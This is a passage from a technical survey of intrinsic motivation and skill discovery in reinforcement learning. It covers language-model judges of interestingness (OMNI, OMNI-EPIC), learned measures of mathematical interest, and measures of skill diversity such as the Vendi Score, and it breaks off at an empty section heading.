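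On the same benchmark, Cho and colleagues report that AMPED scored 15.0 percent higher than contrastive intrinsic control and 9.7 percent higher than APT. They did not compare it with METRA. Removing the diversity reward lowered total task scores by 5.7 percent for the walker, 2.4 percent for the quadruped and 16.5 percent for the arm. Removing random network distillation lowered them by 21.1 percent for the walker and 16.2 percent for the quadruped but made almost no difference for the arm. Scores on individual tasks varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

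## Interestingness taken from people and language models

Measures of distance and coverage still require a designer to choose which differences between behaviours matter. Another approach is to ask people, or a language model trained on human writing.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that an agent can score well on any formula for interestingness without doing anything interesting. An agent that follows learning progress could rearrange silverware into slightly new patterns indefinitely, because it gets better at each one. A person can see that this is dull without being able to say what rule it breaks. People write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, so a language model trained on their writing should have learned to make the same judgement. The designer can then use the model to judge what is interesting instead of writing another formula.

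Using a language model to judge interestingness gives up Oudeyer and Kaplan's requirement that intrinsic measures ignore meaning. The model needs the meaning of the words to choose between "collect wood" and "collect 2 wood". People can also depend on meaning, as the scrambled version of Little Alchemy 2 showed.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI trains one policy on many tasks, each with a written name. The agent does receive a reward for completing a task, but nobody tells it which tasks to practise. During training, the method repeats four steps:

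1. It tests the agent on every task and corrects each success rate for luck. If the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time and a random policy 20 percent, the corrected rate is $(0.6-0.2)/(1-0.2) = 0.5$.
2. It measures learning progress as the gap between a fast and a slow running average of this rate. It first stretches the low end of the scale, so that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.
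3. It puts the task with the highest success rate in an "interesting" set and asks a language model which of the remaining tasks are boring in comparison. It then adds the best task still unsorted to the interesting set and asks again, until it has sorted them all.
4. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If two tasks show equal progress, the agent practises the interesting one 1,000 times as often.

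Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly in the game Crafter. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 repeats, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

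| Environment | Success rate that counts as learned | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress alone | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 20% | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 20% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 60% | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent guided by the language model learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. It also learned more of the repeats, although it rarely chose to practise them. This may be because making tools requires collecting the same materials several times.

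The Crafter and BabyAI results show that ignoring repeats helps. They are weaker evidence that the models had learned human judgements of what is interesting, because the prompts contained part of the answer. One worked example for Crafter marked collecting two or three pieces of wood as not interesting for an agent that could already collect wood. The BabyAI prompt stated that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting.

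The kitchen prompt contained no such examples, but the kitchen comparison changed two things at once. GPT-4 proposed tasks that were meant to be both interesting and learnable, while the agent with learning progress alone received randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. In Crafter and BabyAI, a hand-written rule for which tasks are interesting worked about as well as the language model. The language model's advantage is therefore that nobody has to write the rule, which matters most when the number of possible tasks is unlimited.

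### Generating the tasks as well

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. The system keeps an archive of tasks the agent has learned or failed, starting with three written descriptions. In each round, it picks an archived task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and asks a language model for a new one that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. The model then writes a program that defines the task's simulated world, a reward for progress and a rule for when an attempt ends.

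Before any training, the model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards the new task if it is not interestingly new. The system needs this separate check because the whole archive may not fit in one prompt, and because language models are often better at evaluating proposals than at producing good ones.

If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has mastered. The model also writes a short function that checks whether the robot succeeded. If the robot fails, the model can make the task easier. If the robot still can't learn it, the task enters the archive as a failure.

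In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, and the system then proposed a bridge with both. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks involved no pushing. The system therefore uses a record of successes and failures to estimate what is learnable, without measuring how fast the robot improves.

Faldor and colleagues compare the system with a control they call "learning progress only", but the control doesn't measure learning progress either. It is the same system without the requests for interesting tasks or the separate check.

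To compare variety, Faldor and colleagues mapped the tasks in two dimensions by the similarity of their descriptions and code, then counted the grid cells they filled. The full system filled significantly more cells than the control. But each version had only three runs, and all three runs of the full system would beat all three control runs by chance 1 time in 20. To save computation, these runs also assumed that the robot learned every task.

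In five further runs with real training, the full system produced more tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. A language model decided which tasks were interesting, so this score favours a system that selects its tasks with the same kind of judgement. Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 people whether the robots had completed their tasks, and their answers agreed with the success-checking function 72.7 percent of the time. This agreement does not show whether the tasks were interesting.

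### What mathematicians single out

Testing a language model's judgement against people's requires a record of what people have chosen. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, from November 2026, Silvère Gangloff takes such records from Mathlib, a shared library with about 237,000 hand-written theorems and computer-checked proofs. People single out theorems in three ways. Contributors mark 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files, curators put some on lists such as "100 theorems", and the documentation gives 1,684 a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The three groups hardly overlap.

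Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features that are available as soon as it is proved, including the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the number of levels of earlier results beneath the theorem, and how evenly the results it uses are spread across fields. A statistical model learned how much weight to give each feature, and Gangloff tested it on files not used to train it. For comparison, a language model with 32 billion parameters rated each statement from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). Gangloff hid the theorems' names so that the language model could not recognise famous ones by name.

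The table shows how often each method ranks a theorem that people singled out higher than another theorem from the same field that they didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Levels of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
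| All features known once proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features together do better than any single one, and combining them with the language model does better still. The comparison in the table is a little unfair to the language model, because some of the features describe the proof, which the model was not shown. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it tied with the features on main results and named theorems, and led by 0.045 on curated lists. Gangloff's explanation is that the model encodes which results people teach and survey, and that no feature of a theorem contains this information. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might do better.

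For theorems, adding later use to the features changed the scores by at most 0.003. An agent could therefore judge a theorem when it proves it, without waiting to see whether it is used. This does not hold for definitions, where later use scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the features known at the start and 0.55 for the language model. A definition seems to matter for the results it makes possible, which do not exist when someone proposes it.

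### How far taste is shared

Gangloff also asked how much the three groups of people agree. One set of weights, fitted to all their choices together, can replace the weights fitted to each group. The share of a group's preferences that survives this replacement is

$$s = \frac{A_{\text{common}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

where $A$ is the ranking score with each set of weights. For main results, the common weights score 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783, so $s = 0.258/0.283$, or 91 percent. The share is 99 percent for curated lists and 98 percent for named theorems. The common weights favour theorems with long proofs relative to their statements, many levels of earlier results, and connections to several fields.

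These percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because the common weights were learned partly from each group's choices. Weights learned only from named theorems score 0.706 on main results, which is 73 percent by the same formula.

Giving each field of mathematics its own weights, in case mathematicians in different fields value different things, did not improve the predictions. But Gangloff compared which results individual authors chose to state in the introductions of their research papers, and found small personal preferences that persisted from one half of an author's papers to the other.

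The common weights also partly fit other communities. On a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, a separate library, they scored 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights fitted to that list. But they ranked Metamath's theorems with descriptive names, mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law, below ordinary results. In informal research papers, where many links between results are implicit, the language model scored 0.67, while features of the statement alone scored 0.53.

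All of these tests treat being singled out as a sign of interest, but results are also singled out for other reasons. A result by a well-known author attracts more citations and is more likely to be given a name. A curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to prove in class, and papers may cite a dull lemma because their proofs need it. An interesting result in a little-read paper may also get no attention. Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different records, so a pattern common to all three is unlikely to come from any one distortion. But the people who produced the records share an education and a canon, and the records do not show why they singled out a result.

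### The test of dull variants

The argument for borrowing human judgement depends on a language model recognising trivial variations, and Gangloff tested this too. For each of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants. Gangloff kept those that an automated prover could prove, so a typical group had six candidates, including the original. The judge ranked the original first in 34 percent of groups, against 21 percent for random choice.

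The statistical model at first appeared to do much better, ranking the original statement first in 55 percent of groups. Most of its success came from how well each statement fitted the preceding text in the file, which the file's writers had composed to lead up to the original. Without that clue, the figure fell to 33 percent.

This is a harder test than recognizing that "collect 2 wood" adds little to "collect wood". The judge also rated each candidate separately, whereas OMNI's model is told what the agent can already do and makes a comparison. Even so, the judge's small advantage over chance shows that a model can rank theorems well across a whole library without being able to choose reliably among closely related ones.

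### A measure found by search

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write programs that calculate interestingness, instead of asking it to judge interestingness itself. An agent starts with a few definitions and builds new ones by applying rules. For example, from "$y$ equals $x$ times $z$" it can form "there is some $z$ such that $y$ equals $x$ times $z$", which means that $x$ divides $y$. One of the language model's programs guides what the agent develops next.

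The search for a good program is evolutionary. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes new ones, and each new program guides the agent through several trial runs. A program's fitness is the number of items on a hidden list that the agent rediscovers. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook. One version of the search, EvoAbstract, also extracts useful pieces of code from successful programs for later programs to use.

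The table shows the average number of listed items that the agent found in one minute.

| What guides the agent | From zero, successor and equality | From basic arithmetic | In a field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Preference for concepts built in few steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote without search, average | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| Best of 64 such programs | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
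| Search | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Search with reusable code | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

On average, the programs GPT-4o wrote without search did worse than a one-line rule favoring simple concepts. When the agent began with arithmetic, the programs found through search scored more than twice as high as that rule. A language model can therefore be poor at stating what makes a concept interesting but still help find a good measure of interestingness when its proposals are tested.

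This method still relies on human judgement, through the textbook. Gangloff's weights come from theorems that mathematicians singled out, while Tsoukalas and colleagues reward programs that lead the agent to results in a textbook. A list of known results can't show whether a program would lead to good new mathematics. Even the best programs overrated the concept of equality, which is useful early on, and so produced many redundant or empty statements. The agent found primality when it started from arithmetic, but by then its theory had grown so large that it rarely made good use of the concept.

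### Lessons for people and lessons for machines

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that OMNI in effect chooses what a human would want to learn next, although a machine with a different architecture and different knowledge may learn most from something else. Zhang and colleagues found a small example of this when they added synonyms to Crafter, so that "collect wood" and "gather wood" were separate tasks with the same goal. The language model classified the synonyms as boring, but the agent knew no English and had to learn from scratch what "gather" meant. In this version, the agent learned 307 tasks with OMNI, hardly more than the 302 with learning progress alone, and 389 with the hand-written rule.

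The best reply is that a designer can describe the learner to the judge. When Zhang and colleagues added to the prompt that the agent did not understand synonyms, the number rose to 393. However, they had noticed the problem by comparing with a correct answer. In a new domain, a designer might not know which facts about the learner to mention.

Combining the model's judgements with learning progress helps when the model wrongly labels a task interesting, because the agent practises a task less once it stops improving at it. It doesn't correct the opposite mistake, because the factor of 0.001 leaves the agent little chance to show that it could have improved at a task labelled boring.

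### The model's view of its own limits

Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise another objection, which applies when the language model is itself the learner. They argue that such a model has no special access to what it could still learn, and that it judges a new subject much as it would judge one for somebody else. They also doubt that it can tell promising directions from dead ends in areas people have not yet explored.

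A designer can compensate for the lack of self-knowledge by measuring learning progress from outside, as OMNI and MAGELLAN do. The language model then only has to judge which learnable tasks are worth learning, although past progress is an imperfect guide to what is learnable.

The doubt about unexplored territory is harder to answer. Gangloff compared the judge's ratings of older papers with its ratings of 1,418 papers posted after its release. The judge predicted which results the authors would put in their introductions slightly better for the new papers, with a score of 0.702 against 0.674, so it was not relying on memory of those papers. But the new papers were still by mathematicians working within existing traditions, so the comparison is little evidence of how the judge would do in a subject where no human taste has formed.

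### Copied ideas

A judge of novelty can also fail by accepting something old as new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 24 percent paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. In separate experiments, automated plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch ideas that a model had been instructed to copy.

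Language models also tend to favour machine-written ideas. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports that language models consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, and favoured them even more when comparing them directly with questions from recent papers. Human experts preferred the questions from the papers. Many of the model-written questions were narrow or closely tied to their source material, which the model judges often missed unless the researchers tested for it explicitly.

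One problem is that models rarely rate something as not new. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested them on 1,381 research ideas that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and were off by about one point on average. If the experts' ratings were evenly spread, always answering 3 would be off by 1.2 points on average. On the same ideas, *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that ratings from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, were strongly biased towards the middle of the scale.

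Better prompts may not be enough to fix this. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a judge's accuracy, especially on machine-written ideas. Searching the literature and reasoning for longer helped little and sometimes made things worse.

These results matter less for an agent that learns skills than for one that writes research papers. An agent learning skills needs tasks that are new to it, and copying a task from another paper does no harm if the agent learns from it. Faldor and colleagues make the same point about environments that may resemble the model's training data. Their system's judgement is also easier than a scientific reviewer's, because the system compares each task only with its own archive, not with everything anyone has written.

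But a judge that rarely labels anything "not novel" could also let near-duplicates into that archive. In the OMNI-EPIC run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, the separate check discarded only one of 23 tasks. The task generator may have proposed few dull tasks, or the check may have been too lenient.

The danger grows if designers train the task generator to maximize the judge's ratings. Zhang and colleagues expect such a generator to eventually find tasks that the judge rates highly but people find dull, the same problem they had raised with formulas. They suggest collecting new human ratings as often as necessary and retraining the judge on them.

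## When two skills count as the same

A judge that accepts too much fills an agent's collection with near-duplicates, skills that count as separate but add almost nothing to one another. Finding them requires deciding when two skills are the same, and people can reasonably disagree about this. Suppose the robot in the room can push the ball to the north wall with either its left side or its right side. Someone who only wants the ball moved would count this as one skill, while someone testing the robot's motors would count it as two.

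The disagreement suggests that a set of skills is varied only relative to some way of comparing them. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Every measure of diversity needs a similarity function, a rule that gives two skills a score for how alike they are, with 1 for identical.
2. Logic alone does not favour one similarity function over another.
3. Calling a set of skills "genuinely varied" is therefore incomplete until someone states the standpoint from which they compare the skills.

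### Measures without an obvious similarity function

Counting distinct skills implicitly uses a similarity function that gives exact copies a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) note in *Measuring Diversity* that such a count gives the same score to all collections without exact copies. Two neural-network policies are almost never identical, so the count would just return the total number of skills.

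Counting kinds of skill works the same way, with two skills scoring 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Somebody still has to sort the skills into kinds, and different ways of sorting can give different counts. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, list three ways to sort items: using existing labels, grouping them automatically, or giving each item its own category.

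A discriminator also compares skills, but by an implicit rule. Two skills are alike if it can't tell them apart, which depends on what it observes and how small a difference it can detect. The first step of the argument therefore holds if similarity functions can be implicit.

### The ugly duckling theorem

One might hope to measure similarity objectively by counting the properties that two skills share. In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that this fails if every possible property counts equally. Take four skills:

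- A: stand still in the middle of the room
- B: stand still one millimetre to the left of that point
- C: run to the west wall
- D: switch on the lamp

To compare these skills, we treat a property as the set of skills that have it. "Stands still" is the set {A, B}. Each of the four skills either has a property or lacks it, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible properties, including one that no skill has and one that all of them have.

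A and B share four properties: {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}. A and D also share four: {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Every pair shares four, because each of the other two skills can be in or out of the set, which gives $2^2 = 4$ sets. By this count, standing in the middle of the room is as similar to switching on the lamp as it is to standing a millimetre away. Counting the properties that both skills lack adds another four for every pair, so all pairs remain equally similar. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by the same reasoning, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

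Excluding any of the 16 properties as artificial requires a judgement about which differences matter. For example, nobody would compare skills using {A, D}, which stands for "stands in the middle of the room or switches on the lamp". But its long description isn't enough reason to exclude it, because a language with a single word for {A, D} would make the description short.

The theorem shows that properties need weights, but not whether some weights are better than others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that the importance of a property cannot support a fixed measure of likeness, because it changes with context and interest. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner later gave the example of a zebra, which is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes are given enough weight.

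*Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) formalizes this relativity by defining a collection of distances between agents, one for each possible agent's perspective. For example, two policies that differ only near the lamp might be far apart from the perspective of an agent that often goes there and identical for one that never does.

Variety can still be measured objectively once someone has chosen a similarity function and a formula for combining its scores, because anyone can then check the result.

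### Four ways to choose a standpoint

The most practical approach is to count two skills as the same if they are equally good for every task anyone wants done. In *Skill Decision Transformer*, Sudhakaran and Risi (2023) trained a model to extract skills from recordings of simulated robots, then ran every skill and noted the best score. For one set of half-cheetah recordings, the best score was 44 with either 5 or 32 skills, so the extra 27 didn't improve it. For a more varied set of hopper recordings, the same increase in skills raised the best score from 28 to 81. But a skill for running backwards cannot raise a score for running forwards, so the half-cheetah's extra skills may still differ in ways this score doesn't measure.

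If an agent has no task, a designer would have to list the tasks it might face, and that list would determine which skills are duplicates. Including every conceivable task brings back the problem raised by the ugly duckling theorem. Some task rewards standing on one spot but not a millimetre to its left, so even those two skills would count as different.

Basing distance on the environment's dynamics seems more objective, but the choice of distance still depends on someone's interests. METRA uses the number of steps between two states, which is the same whatever anyone cares about. Someone who cares whether a change can be undone would instead put a broken glass far from a whole one, even if a single step separates them.

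Symmetry could identify skills that are copies of each other. On an empty floor, walking north and walking east are the same movement turned by 90 degrees. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, argue that methods that ignore such symmetries waste effort on redundant variants. They observed that METRA often learns clusters of skills that differ only slightly in direction. In their method, turning the list of numbers that selects a skill also turns the resulting behaviour, so what the agent learns about one direction applies to the others. They prove that, if the environment is symmetric, at least one of the best possible solutions has this property, so in principle the restriction does not lower the best achievable performance. A simulated ant (four runs) and a quadruped (five runs) covered more ground with this method than with METRA.

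This does not show whether walking north and walking east are one skill or two. Chang and colleagues use the symmetry to obtain both, and they measure success by the area covered, which counts them as different. Their distance measure also treats them as different, because a state and its rotated copy can be many steps apart, even though rotating two states together leaves the distance between them unchanged. The designer must also specify the symmetry in advance and make sure the agent's observations are consistent with it. For the quadruped, Chang and colleagues had to recolour the floor because flipping the scene from left to right changed the original colours.

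Imposing a symmetry can remove skills. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot on mirrored copies of its experience. The robot learned to turn equally well in both directions, whereas robots trained without mirroring often favoured one. However, mirroring did not raise the scores for the robot's skills, and it stopped the robot from learning to lift individual feet. Without mirroring, the robot learned to lift one foot but not the others.

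OMNI uses a language model as a stand-in for human judgement. The philosopher D. N. Stamos defends some judgements of overall similarity because they are useful. In his example, someone in the jungle who refuses to treat a tiger like other tigers will probably be eaten. People would agree that standing a millimetre to the left is not a new skill. But their judgements are expensive to collect, and Su and colleagues note that people can judge the diversity of only small sets of texts and may confuse it with quality. People also miss differences they cannot see, such as how hard a robot arm grips a cup.

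These standpoints often give the same answer. Skills that suit different tasks, end many steps apart and look different to people are varied by most standards a user would care about. The choice of standpoint matters most when the answers differ, as with the turned copies.

### What common measures detect and miss

Suppose the robot has four skills, each of which makes it stand still at a point on a line across a three-metre room. The table compares three such sets of skills. In all three, the classifier has access to the robot's exact position, and coverage is the number of 10-centimetre cells in which the robot stands.

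| Positions of the four skills | Classifier accuracy | Cells covered | Average distance between skills | Average distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 mm | 100% | 1 | 1.67 mm | 1 mm |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 m | 100% | 4 | 1.67 m | 1 m |
| 0, 0, 3 and 3 m | 50% | 2 | 2 m | 0 |

*Discriminator accuracy* shows whether skills overlap. It detects the exact copies in the last row but gives the same score to skills that are millimetres apart and skills that are metres apart. High accuracy can also be misleading if the discriminator has trained alongside the skills. Lintunen (2025) explains in *VendiRL* that a powerful neural network can easily overfit to skills that are still nearly random, separating them by chance differences in the data.

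*State coverage* measures how much of the space the skills reach together. Chang and colleagues ran 48 skills and measured the share of grid cells that the robot visited. Coverage doesn't depend on which skill visited which cell, so one skill that wanders everywhere scores as well as 48 skills that each visit a different area. The result changes with cell size. With one-millimetre cells, the first two rows of the table would have the same coverage.

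In practice, skills that score well on accuracy can score poorly on coverage, and vice versa. *Balancing State Exploration and Skill Diversity in Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier methods taught simulated robots either static postures that were easy to tell apart or energetic movements that were much alike. The postures would score higher on classifier accuracy but lower on exploration.

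*Average distance* favours duplicates placed at the extremes, as the last row shows. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Stacking four points on each corner gives an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points over the whole square gives 0.71.

*Distance to the nearest neighbour* is zero for any skill that has an exact copy, so it avoids that mistake. But it can rank sets with many duplicates badly. In another of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, a set in which 15 of 16 points coincide has a total distance above zero, while a set of eight different points that each appear twice has a total of zero, although it is clearly more varied.

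An agent that moves while performing a skill visits many states, so measuring the distance between two skills requires a way to compare these states. The simplest way is to take the distance between the mean states. However, a robot that circles the room has the same mean position as one that stands in the middle.

The *Hausdorff distance* compares whole sets of points. For each point in either set, it finds the nearest point in the other set, and it returns the largest of these distances:

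$$d_H(A,B) = \max\left\{\max_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B} d(a,b),\ \max_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A} d(a,b)\right\}$$

Suppose a robot runs each of two skills 100 times and always ends at the same spot, except in one run of the second skill, when it stumbles and ends five metres away. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets of end points is five metres, so one accident can make two copies of the same skill look different. The Wasserstein distance is only five centimetres, because only a hundredth of the probability has to be moved five metres.

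*One After Another* (Shafiullah and Pinto, 2022) used the Hausdorff distance between end points to evaluate a method that learns skills one at a time, each with its own network. The method beat DIAYN on a hopper, an ant and a swimmer but not on a half-cheetah. On the ant and the swimmer, DIAYN stopped learning after its discriminator reached perfect accuracy, even though its distance score was low.

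Liu and colleagues point out that a measure based on end points cannot distinguish a robot that walks to a place from one that flips its way there. Comparing all the positions along the way isn't always enough. A robot that circles the room clockwise visits the same positions, equally often, as one that circles anticlockwise, so the Hausdorff and Wasserstein distances between their positions are both zero. To separate them, the measure would need to include velocity or the order of the positions.

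### The Vendi Score

Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed a measure that leaves the choice of similarity function to the user. Their *The Vendi Score* (2022) turns the similarities between all pairs of items into an effective number of distinct items. For $n$ skills, the calculation starts with a table $K$ in which the entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between skills $i$ and $j$. It divides the table by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set spreads over independent directions. The score is

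$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If all the skills are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If they are all completely different, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. The similarity function must never produce negative eigenvalues. For two skills with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

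| Similarity of the two skills | Eigenvalues | Effective number of skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

The score can distinguish the three sets of standing skills. If the similarity of two skills is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is their distance in metres, the set spaced by millimetres counts as 1.01 skills, the set spaced by metres as 3.59, and the set with two pairs of copies as 2.00. The choice of unit determines how large a difference must be to matter. If $d$ is in millimetres, the set spaced by millimetres counts as 3.59 skills instead of 1.01.

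A weighted version accounts for how often the agent uses each skill. If the skills are completely dissimilar, it reduces to the exponential of the entropy of their use. An agent that has ten such skills but uses one of them 91 percent of the time and the others 1 percent each has an effective number of only 1.65 skills.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family with an adjustable order $q$, where lower orders are more sensitive to rare items. The general formula is $\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$, which approaches the original score as $q$ approaches 1. For the agent with one favourite skill, the score is 3.4 at order 0.5 and 1.2 at order 2. A low order is more useful for measuring what the agent can do, and a high order for measuring what it usually does.

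### Applying the score to learned skills

Lintunen used the Vendi Score both to evaluate skills and to train them. For the evaluation, he recorded five trajectories from each skill and measured how much the regions they visited overlapped. Around every recorded observation, the method draws a ball that reaches to one of its near neighbours from the same skill. It then calculates the share of each skill's observations that fall inside the other skill's balls, and combines the two shares as

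$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the shares. For example, shares of 0.8 and 0.4 give a similarity of 0.53.

Eight untrained skills counted as 2.646 effective skills by this measure, while eight skills trained to maximise mutual information counted as 7.617, close to the maximum of eight. The untrained result shows how much variety random behaviour already has, so an agent with 2.6 effective skills after training might have learned nothing.

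The trained result is less impressive than it looks, because overlap shares the main weakness of discriminator accuracy. The balls shrink when a skill's observations lie close together, so two skills that hold the robot almost still in positions a millimetre apart could have no overlap and count as different. Training also favoured a high score on this measure, because mutual information rewards skills for avoiding each other's states.

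Lintunen then trained agents in a simple two-dimensional world with the Vendi Score as the reward, using different similarity functions. The resulting sets of eight skills were visibly different.

| What the function compares | How the learned skills differ | Skills it treats as identical |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the mean positions from the origin | They fan out at different angles | Two skills in the same direction, one near and one far |
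| Distance between the mean positions | They move away from each other | Circling a point and standing on it |
| Area over which each skill spreads | Some stay compact and others range widely | Equally compact skills in opposite corners |

When Lintunen combined the two functions in another test, the agent learned 16 skills that varied in both direction and spread. These experiments support the claim that the similarity function determines which kind of variety an agent learns. Lintunen did not test the skills on later tasks, so the experiments do not show which kind is best. The calculation also becomes slow for large sets, because the time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of skills.

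### Axioms for diversity

Choosing a similarity function still leaves the question of how to combine the similarities into one number. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements, or axioms, for a measure on a fixed number of items:

- *Monotonicity*: if some pairs of items move further apart and no pair moves closer, diversity rises.
- *Uniqueness*: replacing a duplicate with an item unlike any other in the set raises diversity.
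- *Continuity*: tiny changes in the distances cannot make diversity jump.

They checked 14 existing measures and found that none meets all three. Average distance fails uniqueness, as the stacked corners of the square show. The Vendi Score fails both monotonicity and uniqueness. In their example, three points lie on a circle, and the similarity of two points is the cosine of the angle between them. Moving the third point further from both others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because replacing a point with its opposite leaves the score unchanged. The third point was already more than a right angle from the first, so the move brought it closer to the point opposite the first.

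Lintunen's function for comparing directions can have a related problem. With plain cosine similarity in two dimensions, at most two eigenvalues are above zero, so the score never exceeds 2, however many skills there are. An agent with eight skills, four copies each of two perpendicular ones, could therefore earn the highest possible reward even though six of its skills are redundant.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that meet all three axioms. One of them considers every group size $k$ from 2 to $n$, finds the group of that size with the largest product of pairwise distances, and adds these products:

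$$\sum_{k=2}^{n}\ \max_{|K|=k}\ \prod_{i<j \,\in\, K} d_{ij}$$

For skills at 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres, the largest product is 3 for a pair, 6 for a group of three and 12 for the whole set, so the total is 21. For two skills at each wall, the total is 3, because every group of three or four contains a copy, which makes its product zero. The calculation is easy for four skills, but 30 skills form about a billion groups. Both measures are NP-hard, so no known method can calculate them quickly for every large set. Whether a measure that can be calculated quickly can also meet the axioms was left as an open problem.

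Other axioms cover sets of different sizes. Tom Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) requires $n$ equally common, completely distinct items to have a diversity of $n$. This requirement makes scores easy to interpret, and the Vendi Score satisfies it. But a list of reasonable axioms may be incomplete. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) proposes four axioms, then shows that measures satisfying them can produce counter-intuitive results, so a fifth is necessary.

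Su and colleagues tested diversity measures by experiment instead. They split diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over the kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). They built sets of 10,000 items from simulated points and Wikipedia texts, changed one component at a time and checked whether each of 21 measures moved in the right direction. Average distance, the most commonly used measure, was worse than several alternatives on all three components. Graph entropy, which is calculated from a network linking the items, was the best overall.

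This ranking may not apply to skills, but the three components do. A robot with nine ways of walking and one way of switching on a lamp has two kinds of skill and poor balance. If the three components are combined into a single score, a low value could come from too few kinds, an uneven spread or kinds that are too similar.

All these axioms and experiments take the similarities or categories as given, so they can rule out a bad way of combining distances but cannot determine whether two skills are far apart.

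### The most varied set and the least

In an experiment by Cathomen and colleagues, whether two skills count as the same depends on what the measure compares. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with several methods and estimated the future states that each skill leads to. They measured how much these estimates varied between skills, once for the robot's position and once for how fast it turned. DUSDi, one of the methods, trains position and turning as separate parts of a skill, each with its own discriminator.

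| Method | Diversity in position | Diversity in turning |
|---|---|---|
| METRA | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| DUSDi | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DIAYN | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Of all the skill sets in the study, METRA's varied most in position and least in turning. Cathomen and colleagues explain that METRA suits quantities without a limit, such as position, because it rewards the robot for moving ever further. Neither measure shows which set is more diverse in general. A user who needs the robot to reach distant places would choose METRA, and one who needs it to turn at different speeds would choose DUSDi.

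### Checks that expose near-duplicates

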